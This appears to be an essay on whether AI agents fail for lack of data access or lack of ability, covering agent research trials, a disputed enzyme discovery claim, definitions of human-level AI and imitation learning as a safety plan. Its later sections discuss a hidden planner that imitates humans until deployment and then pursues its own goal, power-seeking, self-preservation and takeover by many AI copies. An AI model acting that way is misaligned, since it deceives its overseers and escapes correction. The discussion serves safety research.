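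All this makes lack of ability the better explanation, but missing knowledge may also have contributed. The AI reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An experienced researcher knows which criticism is fatal to a paper, largely from years of having her own drafts criticised. That judgement could be tacit knowledge the agents had no access to, or part of the research ability they lacked. One test would be to tell an agent which criticism matters most and see whether it can then repair the study. If it still only adds caveats, not knowing which criticism mattered most wasn't the main problem.

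Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool. It found a more realistic dataset than the one the first agent had mostly used, but otherwise failed in much the same way. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The researchers cite a related result from the research group Epoch, which found that leading models that could keep notes did not get better at a complicated board game over 30 attempts. This fits the earlier doubts about whether notes are enough for learning on the job.

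Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a bias they disclose. The team released reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company limits what the model will do in advanced AI research. The most important gap for the question of access is that no human outsider attempted the same questions with the same six days and tools. Many good researchers might also have failed to write an acceptable paper in that time.

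AI companies make more optimistic claims about agents in their own research, but these are harder to check. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page document about the model. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright, so language models may judge open-ended work too generously.

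### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen researcher

Outsiders know roughly what the agents had to work with in the Bun and research-paper cases, but people disagree about what Claude had to work with in the biology case. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found a previously unknown system in nature "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It includes a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a series of repeated stretches of DNA beside that gene. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system from which scientists developed today's main gene-editing tools.

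According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a huge database of DNA sequences. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and reduced these to the best 20 or so. One agent noticed the repeats in the DNA around an odd enzyme and filed a report for the scientists. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

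People then did the laboratory work. They put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and confirmed that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, what the system is for, or that it could edit genes. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic claimed only to have recognised the repeats and the larger system they suggest, and acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme.

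Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that more than a year before the announcement his group identified the associated RNA molecules by analysing data from a published 2022 experiment. Anthropic says its AI found the same data for itself. He also says that he had worked constantly with Claude over the past three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes.

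Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He sees two possible explanations: information about his research reached the model in training, or, as he thinks more plausible, Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

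The announcement doesn't show whether Anthropic's explanation or one of these others is correct, because all of them lead to the same result. If Claude found the system unaided, the case is evidence of its ability, but if it had absorbed Mestre's drafts, it had access to the answer, and if the scientists steered it, part of the ability was theirs. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people behind Anthropic's technical report are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, one of the developers of CRISPR gene editing. They chose to search among reverse transcriptases, and choosing a good place to look is a large part of research.

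In their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that the session records show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also traced this recognition to internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent noticed the pattern in the data, but weaker evidence about why it thought the pattern worth reporting, since a model that had read about the system in training might also have looked at the sequence and found the repeats.

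Mestre's account is some evidence that the agent didn't need his drafts. His group had analysed published data, so a capable searcher could apparently get a long way without secret information. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his first draft. To test the effect of human direction, it could give agents many enzyme families that no expert had picked and publish every candidate they reported, so that biologists could count how many proved worthwhile.

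Mestre worries that an AI may have had data that nobody meant to give it, whereas the usual worry with self-driving cars is that an AI would lack the data that companies keep to themselves. His suspicion, even if unfounded, may make it harder for AIs to get access to data. He is winding down the projects he ran with Claude and moving to other models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving such tools unpublished results. A car company would have at least as much reason to keep an outside developer's AI away from its test records.

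### An experiment that would separate access from ability

None of these cases compares agents with people who had the same inputs. The Bun agents had nearly full access, but no human team attempted the port. The research agents competed with people who had months to work. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people and agents the same job, with full access for some of each group and restricted access for the rest.

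A car company could supply the jobs. For example, if its cars brake for plastic bags, the task could be to find the cause and fix it without making the cars more likely to hit anything. Participants with full access would get the software, recordings from the cars, old fault reports, a simulator, and time on a closed course with a technician. They could also send written questions to the company's engineers, who would not know whether a person or an agent was asking. Participants with restricted access would get only the software and published papers. The company would judge every solution the same way, in situations no participant had seen.

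The invented results below show how to read such an experiment. Each figure is the share of jobs that a group solves.

| What decides the outcome | People, full access | People, restricted | Agents, full access | Agents, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 80% | 30% | 78% | 28% |
| Ability | 80% | 30% | 35% | 28% |
| What people already know | 80% | 60% | 78% | 28% |

Two numbers summarise each row. If S is the share of jobs solved, the ability gap is the difference between people and agents when both have full access:

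S(people, full) − S(agents, full)

The other number is how much more the agents gain from access than people do:

[S(agents, full) − S(agents, restricted)] − [S(people, full) − S(people, restricted)]

In the top row, the ability gap is only 2 points and both groups gain 50 points from access, so an agent that failed at a real company would probably have failed for lack of access. In the middle row, the ability gap is 45 points. Agents gain only 7 points from access, while people gain 50, so the agents could make little use of the records even when they had them. The research agents behaved in roughly the same way with their reviews and unspent budgets. In the bottom row, agents do as well as people with full access but much worse without it, so they gain 30 points more from access than people do. The people must have filled the gaps with something they already knew, as we would expect from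 the data-access reply if unwritten knowledge matters.

People's knowledge is the hardest thing to control. The company's own engineers would still benefit from years of access even in the restricted group, much as the maintainers in METR's comparison finished jobs far faster than outside contractors. The human participants should therefore come from other companies, though they will still know what they learned from driving a car. The agents' training may have included the answer, so the faults and the software would have to be unpublished. If an agent is allowed six days and stops after two, the early stop should count as poor judgement, because the agent had access to all six.

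The experiment would need many jobs. Researchers need about 80 attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a 20-point difference in how much access helps, they need roughly 165 in each of the four groups. At two days per attempt, the two human groups would take 660 working days, or about a year's work for three engineers. That is expensive for an experiment, but Sumner thought porting Bun by hand would have taken about as much labour. With more money, researchers could restore one input at a time, starting with the recordings, to find out which matters most.

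Two-day jobs would still provide little evidence about decisions whose results take years to appear, such as the choice of sensors. A company could study those decisions with shadow evaluations. It would give agents and outside engineers only the records it had on the day of an old decision and ask what they would have done. Engineers who dealt with the consequences of that decision would then grade the answers.

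## What "human-level" means when access is counted separately

Suppose an AI solved as many problems as human engineers in every part of that experiment. A start-up then asks it to build a self-driving car without a test track, driving records or experienced colleagues, and it fails. One observer might say that the AI was human-level but lacked access to these resources, while another might say that it had never reached human level. They could reach these different conclusions even if they agreed about everything the AI did, because they define "human-level" differently.

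### Tasks, jobs and learning

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a project led by the research group AI Impacts. Under their task-based definition, high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore the advantages of being human, as in jury service, and to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt.

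Building a self-driving car is a task, or many tasks, so a machine that meets this definition can build one, and Shah's conclusion is true by definition. A defender of the data-access reply can then only say that a machine without the engineers' know-how has not reached human level yet. That claim is about how hard human-level AI is to create, so it no longer supports Jordan's view that such an AI would not be enough.

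It's less clear whether the start-up's AI would count. If the only obstacle is an owner who won't lend a test track, it probably would, because the definition is about feasibility and the owner's refusal concerns adoption. But if the AI would fail even with the track and the records, because it couldn't learn what experienced colleagues know, it would not count. The word "unaided" makes the definition stricter still, because it excludes an AI that needs a technician to tighten a camera mount, even though human engineers call technicians too.

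The survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. They gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116, while the forecast for every task was 2047. Grace and colleagues were surprised by the gap, since the two questions sound nearly the same, and do not know what caused it. Perhaps respondents assumed that a "task" comes with everything needed to do it, but that an "occupation" includes the contacts, records and trust that a person builds up at work. The survey did not test this, and its forecasts also changed when the question was worded differently but the definition stayed the same. Respondents who named a year for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away on average, but those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap between tasks and occupations is therefore weak evidence that researchers were thinking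 about access.

GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* uses the same term for a lower standard. Machines meet it if they can do almost all economically relevant tasks, each better than the median person. The median person cannot design a lidar, so a machine might pass with little engineering skill. The definition also excludes tasks that law or custom reserves for humans. Taking legal responsibility for a fleet of test cars is arguably one of these, so an AI could qualify even if no regulator would give it a permit.

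The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, limits its definition to mainly non-physical occupations. That leaves out test drivers and mechanics but includes software engineers. But a software engineer at a car company works with the company's records and her colleagues, and nobody could judge whether an AI did the job as well until it had access to both. The start-up's AI would count as human-level only if we judged it by how it would do at a better-equipped company.

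*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, treats access separately by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Skill alone is a poor measure because a developer can increase it by training a system on enormous amounts of data. ARC Prize, an organisation whose tests follow this idea, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

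For example, suppose an engineer who has studied 100 old faults can find the cause of 60 per cent of new ones. One AI reaches the same 60 per cent after studying 100,000 faults. A second AI has studied none and finds 10 per cent, as the engineer did before she had studied any. The first AI does better than the second on a test of current skill, but on Chollet's measure it learns far less efficiently than the engineer. The second may learn as efficiently as she does, which could be tested by giving it the same 100 faults to study.

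The start-up's AI could therefore be human-level in Chollet's sense, since a lack of records doesn't count against it. This definition also best fits Shah's argument, which has one premise about intelligence and another about inputs.

Chollet's measure is hard to apply to engineers, though. He wants tests that rely only on knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist and that other creatures have goals, but car engineering depends on years of acquired knowledge. A language model has read far more than any engineer but has never sat in a car as it braked, and nobody knows how much reading is equivalent to an hour of riding in one. Even if researchers give the model and the engineers the same 100 faults, they can't equalise the experience each had beforehand.

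### One engineer or a whole company

"Human-level" also leaves open how many humans the AI has to match. No single engineer built a self-driving car, so an AI equal to one engineer would probably fail to build one alone, even with every record and a test track. *On the Measure of Intelligence* notes that companies, markets and science meet common definitions of intelligence, since they adapt and achieve goals in many settings. It argues that people don't call them intelligent because they are not human-like enough.

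Jordan thinks engineers should copy this kind of intelligence. In a 2019 reply to the commentaries on his essay, he imagined Martians who look to Earth for ideas about making their computers more intelligent. They find the human brain too complicated to work out. Then they notice that almost every restaurant in a city has all its ingredients every day, although each person involved knows only a tiny part of what the whole system needs. The system adapts, works at any scale and has lasted for thousands of years, so Jordan considers it intelligent by any reasonable definition.

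He also gave the example of an app that recommends the fastest route to the airport. If many people use it, it sends them all the same way and creates a jam. A better system would let drivers in a hurry pay for the faster road and let others save their money for another day. Jordan thinks no company could collect enough data to work out how much of a hurry each driver is in, because this changes from moment to moment, so he proposes a market in which drivers decide for themselves.

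The example extends the data-access reply to data that no archive could contain, because the driver may not know her own answer until the app shows her a price. But human engineers can't obtain this data in advance either. They would have to build the market and let drivers reveal their preferences, and Jordan gives no reason why an AI couldn't design such a market.

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) applies the idea to language models. He argues that human intelligence is partly social and cultural, and that comparing a language model to a culture is as reasonable as comparing it to a person, because vast numbers of people contributed to its training data. On the podcast Thriving on Overload (*Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI*, 2025), he said that anyone using such a model is "interacting with a collective, not a singular intelligence". In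 May 2026 he argued that AI is better understood as a collective economic system than as a race to superintelligence, according to the notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026).

If Jordan is right, a language model already has some of the social part of intelligence. But he also writes that knowledge is often "local, contextual, and fleeting", and a model trained on the world's text would lack much of that knowledge. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. It is accurate overall, but researchers who relied on its predictions for some unusual proteins with few laboratory measurements could be far too confident.

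Jordan and several colleagues developed a remedy called prediction-powered inference, which corrects a general model with a few local measurements. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

corrected average = average prediction + average of (true value − prediction) over the measured cases

Suppose an AI classifies 3 per cent of a million stops by a company's cars as unnecessary. Engineers then check a random 500 of the million and find ten unnecessary stops that the AI missed, and no necessary ones that it labelled unnecessary. This adds 10/500, or 2 percentage points, to the estimate, which becomes 5 per cent with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. A newcomer with a good general model might therefore need much less local data than a newcomer without one, but would still need someone to check those 500 stops.

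Other knowledge remains local because its owner profits from hiding it. A lidar maker may know that its new sensor is unreliable but have no reason to tell customers. Jordan describes contracts that make such a supplier act on what it knows. Suppose a car company charges sensor makers $100,000 for a trial and pays $2 million if the sensor passes. If an unreliable sensor passes 5 per cent of the time, its maker's expected payment is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000, which only covers the fee. A maker whose good sensor passes 80 per cent of the time can expect a profit of $1.5 million. Makers with bad sensors have no reason to apply, so the car company benefits from their private knowledge without seeing their files. An AI could design this contract, but it would need money and the authority to sign it.

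### An organisation of copies

If one AI can match one engineer, the obvious way to match a company is to run many copies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a group could do better than people, because millions of copies could exchange information much faster than humans can by speaking or writing. It adds that people have trouble coordinating because they differ from one another.

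Bengio and colleagues make the related point that a system trained to imitate people can be more capable than a person. Developers train language models on almost all written text, rather than on one person's writing, so a model can plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. For example, a brake specialist may know little about radar or traffic law, but a model's training text covers all three.

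But an exact imitator would not use this breadth. If it were imitating the brake specialist and was asked about radar, it should answer as poorly as she would. To benefit from the breadth, developers would have to either imitate a whole team, so that the imitated radar specialist could answer, or ask the model for its best answer, which would no longer be imitation of any particular person.

A thousand copies could also make a poor company, because copies with the same weights and files have the same blind spots, so one may not notice another's mistake. Jordan's restaurants get their ingredients because farmers, drivers and cooks each know something the others don't. Copies of an AI could learn different things if one worked at the test track, another read fault reports and a third dealt with the regulator. An organisation of copies would therefore need about as much access as a human company,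 spread over as many places. Shah's argument still works at this scale if each copy gets the inputs of the engineer it replaces and the copies can work together.

### Imitation as a safety plan

The difference between imitating people and matching their results also matters for alignment, because some researchers hope an AI would be safe if it did only what a person would do. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, suggested putting a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and videos, and recording what they type in response. Developers would train a system to predict the group's typing, then stop updating it and run many copies much faster than human speed. Cohen hoped enough of these copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

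Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would imitate people so badly that anyone could tell the difference, and training pushes the system to imitate them well.

Cohen and Hutter then reply to six objections. One, from the researcher David Krueger, is that "do this as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". A system that learned the simpler rule might seize power because power helps with almost any goal. They answer that nobody in the records plans that way. Training favours the rule that best fits all the records, and a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones.

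Another objection is that training might produce a hidden planner, which imitates people until the developers deploy the system and then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such a planner would only approve the output of the part that actually imitates people. That job requires no intelligence, they argue, so further training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler or more useful. They are less sure of this reply than of some others, because it depends on how developers design the network.

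Bengio and colleagues are more worried about imitators, although Cohen is one of them. People lie, protect themselves and seek power, and a model trained on everyone's writing learns to imitate dangerous people too. Even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. No human has ever had a million copies of himself, so the fact that nobody has taken over the world is limited evidence about what an accurately imitated person would do with that advantage.

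Cohen's plan partly addresses this worry by recording only people who sincerely try to follow instructions. He added that the operators could reward the imitated people, control what they learned and watch everything they did. He also thought small errors in copying their values would do little harm, since complete indifference to human life would be a very large error. These are good reasons to trust his imitators more than a language model trained on the whole internet, but they don't show how well-meaning people would behave after years of running at high speed in a computer.

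### What a pure imitator could build

An imitator might be safe but too weak for hard engineering. In one version of Cohen's plan, the system asks a real person what to do whenever it is unsure. That person wasn't there for the earlier steps of the project, so she has to read what the system did and any notes it left. A critic pointed out that a perfect imitator would then behave like someone with amnesia who relies on notes. Cohen agreed, but said that one step could be a large piece of a program and that the project could be well documented. The critic still expected such a person to program less well than someone with a normal memory. That seems likely for a project as long as building a car, because engineers leave so much out of their records.

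John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, examined the more ambitious idea of having a language model imitate alignment researchers to work out how to make AI safe. Developers might prompt a model for an article that a certain researcher will write in 2050. The article would be useful only if it went well beyond what the researcher has already written. But if the model predicts the future well and its predictions include an AI takeover before 2050, it may produce what a hostile AI would publish under the researcher's name.

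Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits. If the model assigns probability p to humanity surviving advanced AI, the imitated research has to supply log₂(1/p) bits of improvement, which is 5 bits for one in 32 and about 20 for one in a million. He expects imitation to supply only a few bits. Developers could alter the model so that it generates text from a future in which AI does not take over. But if the model assigns that future a very low probability, the text may describe a world where a nuclear war or an asteroid prevented the takeover, leaving no research to read. He would still use the method if he had nothing better, starting with dates close to the present.

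Another problem with asking a model for an engineer's report from 2050 is that the report would describe tests nobody has run. The model might correctly predict that the engineer tests a new sensor in heavy rain, but it would have to invent the result. To get real results, a model imitating engineers needs a test track as much as they do.

With access to a test track, an imitator could do new work. Engineers run tests, notice surprises and change their plans, and a system that copied these habits would do its own trial and error. Cohen's imitators would also be fast and numerous, so they could analyse many results even if none was cleverer than a person. People have built self-driving cars, so an accurate imitation of enough people, given the same inputs, should be able to build them too. The weak point in this argument is learning that takes several years, because Byrnes doubts that a system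 with fixed weights can imitate it. If he is right, developers would have to keep updating the system with the results of its work.

### When results replace the human example

Cohen and Hutter do not claim that such a system would be safe. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and similar long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they want regulators to restrict those planners without burdening imitators. Most current AI agents are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The simple argument doesn't cover them, because if an agent gets a higher score for doing something no person would do, training makes that behaviour more likely.

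Developers could try to keep some of the assurance by limiting how far the scores can move the system from human behaviour. In a method called quantilization, the system considers the plans a person might choose, ranks them by expected results and picks one at random from the best fraction q. The system is at most 1/q times as likely as the person to choose any given plan. If the person would choose a disastrous plan once in a million projects and q is 0.01, the system would choose it at most once in 10,000.

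That bound applies when the system chooses a whole plan in one step. If it picks from the better half of the options at each of 20 steps, some sequences of actions become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely, and the bound no longer rules out disaster. Cohen likes the method but considers it an open question whether it can work for many actions in a row. The method also depends on an accurate model of what the person would do.

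Such a model may be hard to build. The critic of Cohen's plan argued that a safe imitator has to copy many details of human behaviour that don't help with the job, including people's values. A system trained on results can ignore whatever doesn't affect its score, so developers might build a powerful and dangerous one before an accurate imitator. Cohen replied that the two would be about equally hard to build, because an AI would have to understand how people think strategically before it could take over the world.

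His reply is about taking over the world, which may require much more understanding of people than engineering does. Apple's simulated drivers learned to drive well by being scored, without copying anyone. An AI engineer trained in a similar way might design a good braking system long before anyone could imitate a brake specialist accurately, and a car company would have a commercial reason to use it.
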